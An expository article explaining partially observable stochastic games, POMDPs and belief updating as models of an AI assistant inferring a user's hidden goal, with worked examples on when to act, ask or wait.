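# Partially observable stochastic games and beliefs about the user: how an AI assistant can act on what it cannot see

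## What an AI assistant cannot see, and how the situation is modelled

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents acting in the same environment, where each agent sees only part of that environment and has its own measure of success. AI researchers adopted the model for problems such as coordinating robot teams. It also fits a user who wants to get something done and an AI assistant that acts beside them. Whether the assistant's actions help depends largely on facts about the user that the assistant cannot observe, but it still has to act or wait.

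Suppose an office worker opens the company's document program to get a report. The user wants either last year's finished report, which is in an archive folder, or a new one based on the company template. The assistant does not know which, and it sees only what the user clicks. The first click opens a folder called "Reports", which leads to both the archive and the template. The assistant can open last year's file, start a new document from the template, ask which one the user wants, point out where the archive is, or do nothing for now.

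Most obviously, the assistant cannot see the user's goal. It also cannot see what the user knows or believes. A user who clicks on the template may still prefer last year's report, but not know about the archive or wrongly believe that a colleague deleted the report. The user's mood and capacity are hidden too, and they affect how the user responds to help. A user in a hurry will resent a question that a relaxed user would welcome. In *When not to help*, for instance, a 2025 paper on lasting human-AI collaboration, the assistant chooses whether to give advice. It observes the task and the person's decisions, but not how engaged the person is or how inclined they are to follow advice.

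The assistant can also change some of the hidden facts. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach cannot see the learner's skill directly, and that skill changes during practice, partly because of how much the coach helps.

The user also lacks some information. The user knows the goal but cannot see what the assistant has inferred from the clicks so far, or what it is about to do. The program may also hold facts that only the assistant can look up, such as the archive's location. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, points out that designers can show users some of this hidden information. Its example is OctoPocus,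 a guide for gesture commands that displays, while the user is still moving, the system's current estimate of how likely each gesture is. The paper also notes that users may be unable to observe some of their own states, so the assistant cannot always find out what it needs to know by asking.

### From one agent to several

The simplest model of decisions over time has one agent and no hidden facts. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of four things:

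- a set of states S, where a state covers everything about the situation that affects what happens next or how good it is;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), a number for how good or costly that step was.

"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier events make no further difference to what happens next. If the user's last two clicks both matter, the modeller can still satisfy this assumption by including both in the state, though this makes the problem larger. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the office example were modelled as an MDP, the assistant could read the user's goal directly from the state and open the right report.

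In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the assistant no longer has that access. The model adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early treatment of this problem. In the example, the goal is now part of the state and the click is the observation. Users with either goal might open "Reports", so the click alone does not reveal the goal, and the assistant does better using its whole history of observations and actions. It can condense that history into a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see.

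A POMDP still has only one decision-maker. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) had already introduced a model with more than one, which Solan and Vieille (2015) call the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, or Markov game, has a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function and a reward function for each player. At every stage each player chooses an action, and the state and the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015). In the standard version, all the players see the state. Modelling the office example this way adds a second agent, but it also lets the assistant see the user's goal again.

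A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) models several agents acting under partial observation. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a starting distribution over states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a rule for transitions and observations, and a single reward that all the agents share. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test language models on phone support. The assistant can look up customer records and switch on roaming for a line. The user, simulated by a second language model, can read the phone's status and turn off airplane mode. Neither has direct access to the other's tools. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether the fault is gone at the end.

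Such a model can represent conversation using the actions and observations it already has. In τ²-bench, a message is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. *State Uncertainty*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, treats communication the same way. When the office assistant asks "last year's report or a new one?", the question is an action, and the user's reply is the assistant's next observation.

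A POSG differs from a Dec-POMDP in one respect: each agent has its own reward function. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, introduced the model to artificial intelligence, though game theorists had studied close relatives since the 1950s. In a symposium version of that paper, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) write the game as a tuple

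(I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ})

Here I is the set of agents, S the set of states and b₀ the probability distribution over the starting state. Each agent i has actions Aᵢ, observations Oᵢ and a reward function Rᵢ. A joint action a contains one action from each agent, and a joint observation o contains one observation for each agent. P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that a moves the game from s to s′ and produces o. Each agent receives only its own part of o and tries to maximise its own total reward.

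| Model | Agents | Each agent observes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the whole state | one |
| POMDP | one | part of the state, or a noisy version | one |
| Stochastic game | several | the whole state | one per agent |
| Dec-POMDP | several | part of the state, or a noisy version | one, the same for all |
| POSG | several | part of the state, or a noisy version | one per agent |

The other four models are special cases of the POSG. A POSG with only one agent is a POMDP, and a POSG in which every agent observes the true state is a stochastic game. Because the POSG is so general, exact solutions can be computed only for very small games.

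An assistant that wants exactly what the user wants can be modelled with a Dec-POMDP, and much research starts from this case. In an assistance game, the assistant and the user share a reward, but only the user knows the goal that defines it, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). A shared reward does not fit the drone coach of Wang and colleagues. The learner is rewarded for performance in the current attempt, including any help from the coach, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly from that point on if all help stopped. The coach therefore sometimes does better by letting the learner crash, even though a learner who only wants a good lap will rely on its help.

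In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two rival methods. This is encouraging for the coach as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for the separate reward, because the coach also adjusted its help to the drone's situation from moment to moment. The office assistant could face a milder form of the same choice: it can open last year's file for the user now, or show the user where the archive is, which may help more next year.

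### One round between user and assistant

A POSG does not specify what the state contains or who moves when. Gori and colleagues specify both for assistance. They split the interface into an active part, the assistant, and a passive part, the task, which changes predictably when somebody acts on it. The full state then consists of a task state, a user state and an assistant state. In the office example, the task state is the contents of the program and what is on the screen. The user state contains the user's goal, knowledge and mood. The assistant state contains whatever the assistant has stored about the user, including any belief about the goal.

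One round has four steps:

1. The user observes and updates the user state. The user looks at the screen, notices the folder "Reports" and perhaps remembers that old reports used to be there.
2. The user acts, and the task state changes. The user's policy produces a click, and the folder opens.
3. The assistant observes and updates the assistant state. It registers the click and the open folder. The goal is not among its observations, so all it can do is revise its estimate.
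4. The assistant acts, and the task state changes again. It might open a file, put a question on the screen or leave everything as it is.

The next round begins with the user looking at the result. Four kinds of function describe each round. An observation function for each agent gives the probability of each observation in the current joint state. An internal transition function gives the probability of an agent's new inner state, given the old one and the observation. Each agent's policy then turns inner state and observation into an action, and an external transition function gives the effect of that action on the task. Any of these steps can carry a positive or negative reward. A click takes the user a little effort and an unwanted document causes some irritation, while the right report on the screen brings the main benefit.

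In a standard POSG all agents act at once, but here they take turns. Gori and colleagues make the two formally equivalent by adding the turn number to the state and giving an empty action, or "no-op", to any agent who is waiting for a turn. They accept that two careful people may still model the same interaction differently. If a user has forgotten where the archive is, for example, one person could model this as a user state that decayed over time, and the other as an imperfect observation of something the user had already learned.

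With the round in place, they can define assistance. Write π_U for the user's policy, π_A for the assistant's policy and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards that the user receives. The value of the pair of policies to the user is

J(π_U, π_A) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the interaction could run, given the two policies. The best assistance is the policy π_A that makes J as large as possible for the given π_U. Because J adds up rewards over the whole interaction, a question that costs the user a moment can still be the best action if the answer prevents a longer detour. Gori and colleagues contrast this with an older tradition, mixed-initiative systems, in which the software weighs only the immediate costs and benefits of stepping in.

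The definition does not explain how an assistant can give the best assistance when it usually has no direct access to the user's rewards. Gori and colleagues give this lack of access as one reason for choosing the POSG over the Dec-POMDP. Their other reason is that an assistant might weigh the long term more heavily than the user does, to compensate for the user's preference for quick gains. This second reason is hard to reconcile with the definition. If J counts only what the user values now, an assistant that optimises for something else is no longer giving the best assistance. The drone coach is an example, unless the learner's reward includes flying well alone. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the user's reward, because the mathematics does not determine it. Observing the user's behaviour does not determine it either, since, as Gori and colleagues point out, one can construct a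 reward function that makes any observed behaviour optimal.

### Why the user is not part of the scenery

A designer might still ask whether the model needs a second agent. The assistant could treat the user as part of the environment, like an unreliable network, and learn from experience what tends to follow each of its actions. That would turn the game back into an MDP or a POMDP, for which far better algorithms exist.

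To see what goes wrong, follow the task from one assistant action to the next. Let x be the task state when the assistant takes action a, y the state in which that action leaves the task, and x′ the state when the assistant's turn comes round again. In between, the user takes some action u. If the user's choice depends only on what is on the screen, then

P(x′ | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, a) · π_U(u | y) · P(x′ | y, u)

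where the sum runs over all y and u. The left-hand side is what the assistant takes to be the behaviour of its environment. The middle factor on the right is the user's policy. If that policy stays the same, the left-hand side does too, and the single-agent view is sound even when the user is erratic, because a fixed probability can describe erratic behaviour. If the user's policy changes, the assistant's "environment" changes with it. Standard algorithms for MDPs assume a transition function that does not change, so their guarantees of finding the best policy lapse.

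Users change their policies in response to the assistant's actions. Suppose the developers train the office assistant on records from before its release, in which people who opened "Reports" and then paused mostly wanted the template. The assistant starts a new document whenever it observes that pattern. People looking for last year's report soon tire of closing blank documents and use the search box instead. People who want the template find that pausing now produces one, and begin to pause on purpose. Within weeks the same clicks carry different information, and the old records no longer describe how people use the program. Training on fresh records helps only until users adjust to the new version.

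The rewards become misleading as well. Suppose users get quick at closing the unwanted document and finding the archive themselves. They still get the right report, so the assistant receives a good reward for a bad action. Gori and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, since the user may be doing most of the work and an assistant that does not represent the user as an agent cannot detect this.

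Gori and colleagues argue from theory, which does not show how large this loss is in practice. The two worked examples in their paper use simulated users and do not compare an assistant that has a user model with one that doesn't. The loss may be small for a person who uses a program once or whose habits are firmly set.

The argument does not rule out every single-agent model. Wang and colleagues trained their drone coach on a POMDP, making the learner's skill a hidden part of the state and specifying fixed probabilities for how success and failure change it. The learner's behaviour shifts over time, but the algorithm only requires the rule for those shifts to be fixed. Gori and colleagues likewise expect most assistants to run on a single-agent model once in use. The designer has to think about two agents first to know which facts about the user that model must contain.

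## How to keep a belief and act on it

If the designer knows how likely each user action is under each goal, and these probabilities stay fixed, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. The assistant cannot follow a rule such as "if the user wants last year's report, open it", because it never observes what the user wants. Its policy has to depend on what it has observed and done so far.

An assistant can act on the latest observation alone, which takes the least computation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that does this in a building where many corridors look alike. The robot does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and it can get stuck in a loop. Choosing actions partly at random gets it out of some loops, but to act really well it has to use its memory of earlier actions and observations.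 The office assistant has a similar problem if the user opens the folder "Reports" and then resizes the window. The resizing has nothing to do with the user's goal, so an assistant that looks only at the latest event misses the useful one, the opening of the folder.

### Updating the belief

A belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief is

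b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the agent computes the right-hand side for every s′ and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. That total is P(o | b, a), the probability of the observation given the old belief and the action.

This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for changes in the state. The sum predicts the new state by moving probability from each old state to the states the action might lead to. The factor O then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely.

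Kaelbling and colleagues show both steps with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. The robot recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and the robot stays where it is if a move would take it off the end of the row. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the three squares that are not the goal. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now probably at the east end, which it could not have worked out from any single observation.

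In the office example, let the state be just the user's goal, leaving aside what the user knows about the archive. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the user wants the old report and 0.4 that the user wants a new one. The goal stays the same while the user clicks, so the prediction step changes nothing. Suppose that a user who wants the old report opens the folder "Reports" with probability 0.8, and a user who wants a new report opens it with probability 0.3. These two numbers are a very small user model. When the user opens the folder, the assistant computes

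old report: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

new report: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The total is 0.60, so the new belief is 0.80 for the old report and 0.20 for a new one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 matters, so each action of this kind multiplies the odds in favour of the old report by 8/3. If the user then sorts the folder by date and scrolls down to last year, and each of these actions has the same probabilities, the belief rises to 0.914 and then 0.966. A fourth such action takes it to 0.987. It never reaches 1, because a user who wanted a new report could have done all of this too.

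The calculation treats every action as new evidence. But if the user opened the folder a second time only because it had closed by accident, the second click would add almost no evidence, and an assistant that counted it in full would become too confident. To avoid this, the modeller has to include what happened to the folder in the state and make the second click's probability depend on it.

### Why the belief can replace the history

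The assistant could also store its starting belief and every action and observation since, which Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls the "complete information state". This record loses no information, but it gets longer at every step, whereas a belief stays the same size.

In a POMDP, the belief loses nothing that matters for the choice of action either. This follows from three properties:

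- The expected immediate reward of an action depends on the history only through the belief. It is r(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s.
- The probability of each possible next observation also depends only on the belief and the action.
- The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation.

If two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both. The proof works backwards from the last step, where each action has the same expected reward after either history. One step earlier, the immediate rewards are again the same, and so are the chances of reaching each next belief, whose value has already been shown to be the same for both histories. The argument repeats back to the first step. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning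 and reinforcement learning*, use this argument to prove that every summary of the history with these properties is a sufficient statistic for choosing actions.

For example, suppose the user opens "Reports" and then does something else, which has probability 0.2 under the first goal and 0.7 under the second. The belief in the old report rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and then falls to 0.53. If the two actions come in the opposite order, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.53. Since both orders lead to the same belief, the assistant has no reason to act differently after them.

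Sufficiency turns the hidden-state problem into one without a hidden state. The agent cannot see s, but it can always compute b. It can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a new MDP, the belief MDP, with r(b, a) as the reward. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward looks odd, since the agent seems to earn it just for believing that things are going well. But if the agent's model of the world is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, and r(b, a) is the reward it will really get on average. The best policy satisfies

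V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, b′ is the belief that follows each one, and V(b) is the most that the agent can expect to earn from belief b onwards. The discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

The new MDP is fully observed, but it has infinitely many states, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. *Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) summarises how hard this makes the problem. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-hard problems. With no limit on the steps, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it in every case. The exact methods that Hauskrecht tried could not solve even a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight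 observations. Approximate solvers now handle much larger problems.

An assistant generally needs to use its history, unless the latest observation contains everything relevant, but the theory does not require it to maintain a belief. A belief is only one lossless summary of that history. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the full history always qualifies as another, and they give cases where something simpler than a belief does too. In one case, an operator cannot see how much a machine has worn between inspections. The operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. Recording these two facts, unlike computing a belief, does not require knowing how fast the machine wears.

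Instead of a belief, the office assistant could keep two counts, the number of user actions that favour the old report and the number that do not. With a table that gives the best action for each pair of counts, it would behave exactly as it would with a belief. It would not handle probabilities while running, although whoever drew up the table would have needed them. A trained neural network can also learn an approximate summary from data, without anybody writing out a belief.

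A summary may also leave out things the agent will observe. If the office program displays a clock, the assistant does not have to remember the time just to predict what the clock will show next, as long as the time is irrelevant to the goal and the rewards.

In some cases, a belief about the current state is not sufficient. Hauskrecht mentions models with delayed observations or actions. If clicks reach the assistant two steps late, it needs a belief about the situation two steps ago and a record of what it has done since. Subramanian and colleagues show that these two together are sufficient.

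### Acting or asking

To choose an action, the assistant also needs to know what each outcome is worth. Suppose the right help is worth 10 to the user and the wrong help −20, since an unwanted document interrupts the user and takes time to clear away. A question costs 1. Assume for now that the user always answers correctly, that the assistant then gives the right help, and that later rewards count in full. If p is the belief in the old report, the three options are worth

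open last year's report: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

start a new document: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

At a belief of 0.80, opening the old report is worth 4 and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask, even though opening the report would be right four times out of five. A fast user may take several more actions before the assistant has a turn, and the table shows how the values change in that case.

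| Actions that favour the old report | Belief in the old report | Open last year's report | Start a new document | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | −2.00 | −8.00 | 9 |
| one | 0.800 | 4.00 | −14.00 | 9 |
| two | 0.914 | 7.43 | −17.43 | 9 |
| three | 0.966 | 8.98 | −18.98 | 9 |
| four | 0.987 | 9.61 | −19.61 | 9 |

Opening the report is better than asking when 30p − 20 exceeds 9, or when p exceeds 29/30 (about 0.967). After three actions, p is just below this threshold, and after four the assistant should open the report. By symmetry, it should start a new document without asking when p is below 1/30, and it should ask when p is between the two thresholds.

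More generally, let G be the value of the right help, W the value of the wrong help and c the cost of a question. For the more likely goal, acting beats asking when its probability is above

1 − c / (G − W)

The threshold is high when the difference in value between right and wrong help is large compared with the value lost by asking. If the user could close an unwanted document quickly and still get most of the benefit, so that W was 5 instead of −20, the threshold would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. After a single click, the assistant could then just as well open the old report as ask.

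Asking is less useful when the user's answer may be wrong. Suppose the user answers wrongly 5% of the time, perhaps by misreading the question, and the assistant can ask only once and then follows the answer. Asking is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 7.5, and the threshold for acting without asking falls to about 0.917. At a belief of 0.80, asking is still clearly better.

On a graph of value against p, each option in the original example is a straight line, and the assistant always picks the highest. The curve this produces is high at both ends, where the assistant is sure of the goal, and lower in the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal value over any fixed number of steps always has this convex, bowl-like shape. A very uncertain agent can seldom choose an action that fits the true state, so it tends to get less value. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that an agent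 should gather information only when the resulting gain in value is greater than the value lost in gathering it.

### Two shortcuts that fail

Because exact solutions take a lot of computation, designers look for simpler rules. An obvious one is to act as if the most probable state were the true one. In the office example, this means opening last year's report as soon as the belief passes 0.5. At a belief of 0.80, the rule earns 4, while asking would earn 9. At the starting belief of 0.6, it earns 11 less than asking. Above 29/30 it loses nothing by not asking, so it can look adequate in tests where the user's goal is nearly always clear.

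The rule fails because it uses only the most likely goal and discards how likely that goal is. It produces the same action whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Kaelbling and colleagues make this point about their robot, which should read a sign or look for a landmark when it is lost. It can do so only if its policy accounts for its uncertainty.

The second shortcut keeps the whole belief but simplifies the future. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it under the name QMDP. The designer first solves the easier MDP in which the agent sees the state. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly with full knowledge. The agent weights these values by its belief and picks the action with the highest score:

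choose the a that maximises Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The rule accounts for uncertainty when choosing the present action, but assumes the agent will know the state from the next step on. This assumption makes the rule easy to compute. It is also why *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes the rule as a poor fit for tasks in which the agent has to gather information deliberately.

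Give the office assistant one more option, waiting for a turn, which costs 0.5 because the user gets help later. At a belief of 0.80 the QMDP scores are

open last year's report: 4

ask: −1 + 10 = 9

wait: −0.5 + 10 = 9.5

Waiting has the highest score because the rule treats the goal as known after any action, and waiting reaches the next step with the smallest penalty. Now suppose the user has gone to fetch a coffee. No click arrives, which is equally likely under both goals, so the belief stays at 0.80. The scores don't change either, and the assistant keeps waiting for as long as the user is idle. After 20 turns the delay penalties add up to 10, which equals the reward for the right help. With this idle user, waiting one turn and then asking has a true value of 8.5, compared with 9 for asking immediately.

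The same rule does better when the user is active. Three more user actions that favour the old report would raise the belief to 0.987, at which point opening the report scores 9.61 and beats waiting. The assistant would then open the report without having asked a question, with a penalty of 1.5 for the delay.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in an even smaller example. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses which of two equally likely states it is in. It can also wait, which earns nothing and reveals nothing. Guessing is best, with an expected reward of 0.5, but QMDP gives waiting a score of γ, which is at least 0.9 in the example. A more careful method, the fast informed bound, assumes the agent learns the state only after a delay of one step. Since the state changes with probability 0.2 while the agent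 waits, this method gives waiting a score of 0.8γ, which is closer to the true value but still above 0.5.

These scores are too high by construction, since extra knowledge can only help the agent. They are useful as upper limits on what any policy could achieve, and Krale and colleagues use such limits to speed up an exact-style solver. Using an upper limit directly to choose actions causes problems.

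QMDP sometimes selects information-gathering actions, even ones that are never worthwhile when the state is visible. Hauskrecht had noted this before *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) argued that QMDP and similar methods never take an action whose only use is to provide information. The paper's example is the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, and opening the other gives 0. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. The paper argues that an agent that knew the tiger's location would never listen, so QMDP never listens either and picks a door at random, for an average reward of 50. But the QMDP formula gives listening a score of −1 + 100 = 99, so the agent listens.

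In the office example, if waiting were not an option, QMDP would choose to ask the question, by 9 to 4. That is the right choice, but the question would still score 9 if the user never answered. QMDP scores an action the same whether or not it brings information, so whether it asks depends on how the other available actions score.

### What free information is worth

For a single agent, an observation that costs nothing never has negative expected value. Arora and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let V_π(b) be the value of following plan π from belief b, and let b_o be the belief after observation o. Then

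Σ P(o | b) · max over π of V_π(b_o) ≥ max over π of V_π(b)

with the sum running over all possible observations. The left-hand side is the average value when the agent observes first and then picks a plan. The right-hand side is the value when it has to pick without the observation.

After an observation, the agent can still ignore it and follow the plan that was best beforehand. On average, this earns exactly what the plan was worth before the observation. Choosing the best plan separately for each observation therefore cannot do worse on average.

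The value of an observation can also be zero. Suppose the office assistant's belief that the user wants last year's report is 0.80, and it must open one of the two documents without asking. It first sees one more user action, without penalty. With probability 0.70 the action favours last year's report and the belief rises to 0.914. With probability 0.30 it does not, and the belief falls to 0.533. Last year's report is the better choice in both cases, so the observation doesn't change what the assistant does and its value is zero. Now suppose the assistant can also leave the user alone, for a value of 0. At 0.533, this is better than opening last year's report, which is worth −4. The average value with the observation is then 0.70 × 7.43 + 0.30 × 0 = 5.2, compared with 4 without it. The observation is now worth 1.2 because it can change what the assistant does.

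The theorem depends on the agent's probabilities being right. Suppose the four actions that raised the belief from 0.6 to 0.987 were in fact equally common among users with either goal. They would then be no evidence of the user's goal, so the correct belief would still be 0.6. The assistant would open last year's report, expecting 9.61, but would get −2 on average. If it hadn't observed those four actions, it would have asked the user and earned 9.

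The observation also must not change anything else. Asking the user a question fails this condition because it interrupts them and may change what they do next. Even a silent observation may fail it if the user knows the assistant is watching and behaves differently as a result.

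## Why a belief about the world is not enough when the user also acts

In the office example so far, the user's clicks depended only on the user's goal. But users also remember what they have already seen and tried, and this affects what they click next. The assistant observes only part of this history.

Suppose the folder "Reports" is open and the assistant believes with probability 0.8 that the user wants last year's report. The archive is easy to overlook, so a user who wants last year's report opens it next with probability only 0.3. A user who wants a new report opens it with probability 0.1. The probability that the next click opens the archive is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

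Now suppose the assistant first displays a hint that old reports are in the archive, and the hint disappears after a few seconds. Half of all users notice it, whatever their goal. Users who notice it and want the old report open the archive with probability 0.9, and everyone else behaves as before. Once the hint is gone, the screen looks the same as if it had never appeared. The assistant has learned nothing about the user's goal, so its belief that the user wants the old report is still 0.80. But the probability that the next click opens the archive is now 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

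The assistant has the same belief about the goal and the screen in both cases, yet it should expect different clicks. This cannot happen in a POMDP, but here the next click also depends on whether the user noticed the hint, which is part of the user's history.

### A joint belief over the state and the user's history

Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that in a POMDP, the agent's own history contains all the information in the system that bears on the hidden state. When a second agent also acts, the first has to predict actions that depend on a history it cannot see. The assistant therefore needs a joint belief b(s, h), which assigns a probability to every combination of a state s and a user history h. The user's goal is part of s and also the first entry in h, because the user knows it from the start.

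Suppose the assistant takes action a and the user takes action u. The state changes from s to s′, the assistant observes o and the user observes z. The user's new history h′ is h with u and z added at the end. The assistant's new belief is

b′(s′, h′) ∝ π_U(u | h) · Σ P(s′, o, z | s, a, u) b(s, h)

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts the new state and corrects for the assistant's observation, as in a POMDP. The new factor is π_U(u | h), the user's policy, which gives more weight to histories after which the user was likely to do u. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, derive an update of this kind, except that their histories record only the other agent's observations.

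Suppose the user in the office can either open the archive or preview a template, and previews a template twice in a row. Each time, a user who wants the old report previews a template with probability 0.1 if they noticed the hint and 0.7 if they missed it. A user who wants a new report previews a template with probability 0.9 each time.

| Goal | Hint | After the hint | After one preview | After two previews |
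|---|---|---|---|---|
| old report | noticed | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| old report | missed | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| new report | noticed | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| new report | missed | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

After two previews, the user is still slightly more likely to want the old report, with a probability of 0.55. The most probable explanation is that the user wants that report and missed the hint, so the assistant should perhaps show the hint again.

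A simpler assistant could store only a belief about the goal and use the average probability of a preview, 0.4, for everyone who wants the old report. After one preview, its belief that the user wants the old report would be 0.64, the same as the fuller assistant's. After two, it would be 0.44, and the assistant would lean towards the wrong conclusion. It cannot record that the first preview was also evidence that the user had missed the hint, which makes a second preview less surprising.

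If the user's policy is known and fixed, the joint belief over the state and the user's history is a sufficient statistic, because the two together behave like the state of an ordinary POMDP. But this belief grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the user has three possible actions and two possible observations per step, each step adds one of six action-observation pairs to the history. After ten steps there are 6¹⁰ possible histories, about 60 million, and the belief needs a probability for each of them in each state.

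An assistant that sees every click has fewer possible histories to track, because only the user's observations remain uncertain. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after ten steps, but the number still doubles with each step and passes a million after twenty. A designer can keep the list short by assuming that users remember only a few facts, such as whether they noticed the hint.

### Tracking plans instead of histories

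The user's history matters to the assistant only because it affects what the user will do from now on, so the assistant doesn't need to distinguish histories that lead to the same future behaviour. Bernstein and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm for POSGs, where an agent's belief is a probability distribution over states and the other agents' remaining plans. Each plan is a policy tree, which gives an action for the present step and an action for every observation that might follow, up to the last step. For example, "Open the folder, then open the archive if you see it and use the search box if you don't" is a policy tree with two steps.

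The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. It starts with all the one-step trees, puts every possible first action in front of them to get the two-step trees, and so on. After each round, it deletes any tree that an agent could do without, whatever that agent believes. Each deletion leaves the other agents with fewer trees to allow for, which may make some of their own unnecessary, so the algorithm checks each agent in turn until it finds nothing more to delete. When all agents share a reward, the best combination of trees survives. When they don't, the algorithm usually leaves each agent with several trees and does not choose between them.

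The number of trees grows even faster than the number of histories. An agent with two actions and two observations has 2 trees for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on two network nodes that share a channel, where messages collide if both nodes send at once. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, listing every tree worked for up to three steps. The algorithm kept only about 1% of the trees but still reached only four steps. Modern computers have far more memory, but each extra step roughly squares the number of trees, so the added memory allows only a few more steps.

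Deleting inferior plans also assumes that no agent follows them, but users often do. An assistant could instead work with a short list of plans that people do follow. Somebody would have to supply that list, and the assistant would struggle to understand a user whose plan isn't on it.

### Tracking models of the other agent

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead use the interactive POMDP, in which the agent has a belief about the physical state and about models of the other agent. A model consists of the other agent's history, a rule that turns histories into action probabilities, and a description of what the other agent can observe. The rule can be as simple as making every action equally likely. It can also be what they call intentional, meaning that the other agent has its own belief and reward function and chooses the best action given both. To predict that action, the first agent solves the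 other's decision problem.

At each step, the agent predicts what the other agent will do under each model of it and how the state will change. It also predicts what the other agent will observe and how that will change the other agent's belief. It then uses its own observation to correct these predictions together. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents cannot observe each other's models or change them directly, so an assistant can change what a user believes only through something the user observes. Under these assumptions, they prove that a belief over both the state of the world and the models of the other agent is a sufficient statistic, which means it can replace the history.

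The example is the tiger problem with two agents, i and j, who face the same two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. It also hears either a creak, which suggests that the other agent opened a door, or silence, which suggests that the other agent listened. This second signal is correct with probability 0.90. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the next step. Agent j's choices don't affect i's reward directly, but if j opens a door, everything i has heard about the tiger becomes useless.

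Agent i starts with no information about the tiger and knows that j has none either. Opening a door has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 for j, so i can infer that j will listen. After listening, j's belief that the tiger is on the left will be 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the growl j hears. Agent i listens at the same time, hears a growl from the left and no creak, and updates its own belief.

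| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | Before i's observation | After i's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

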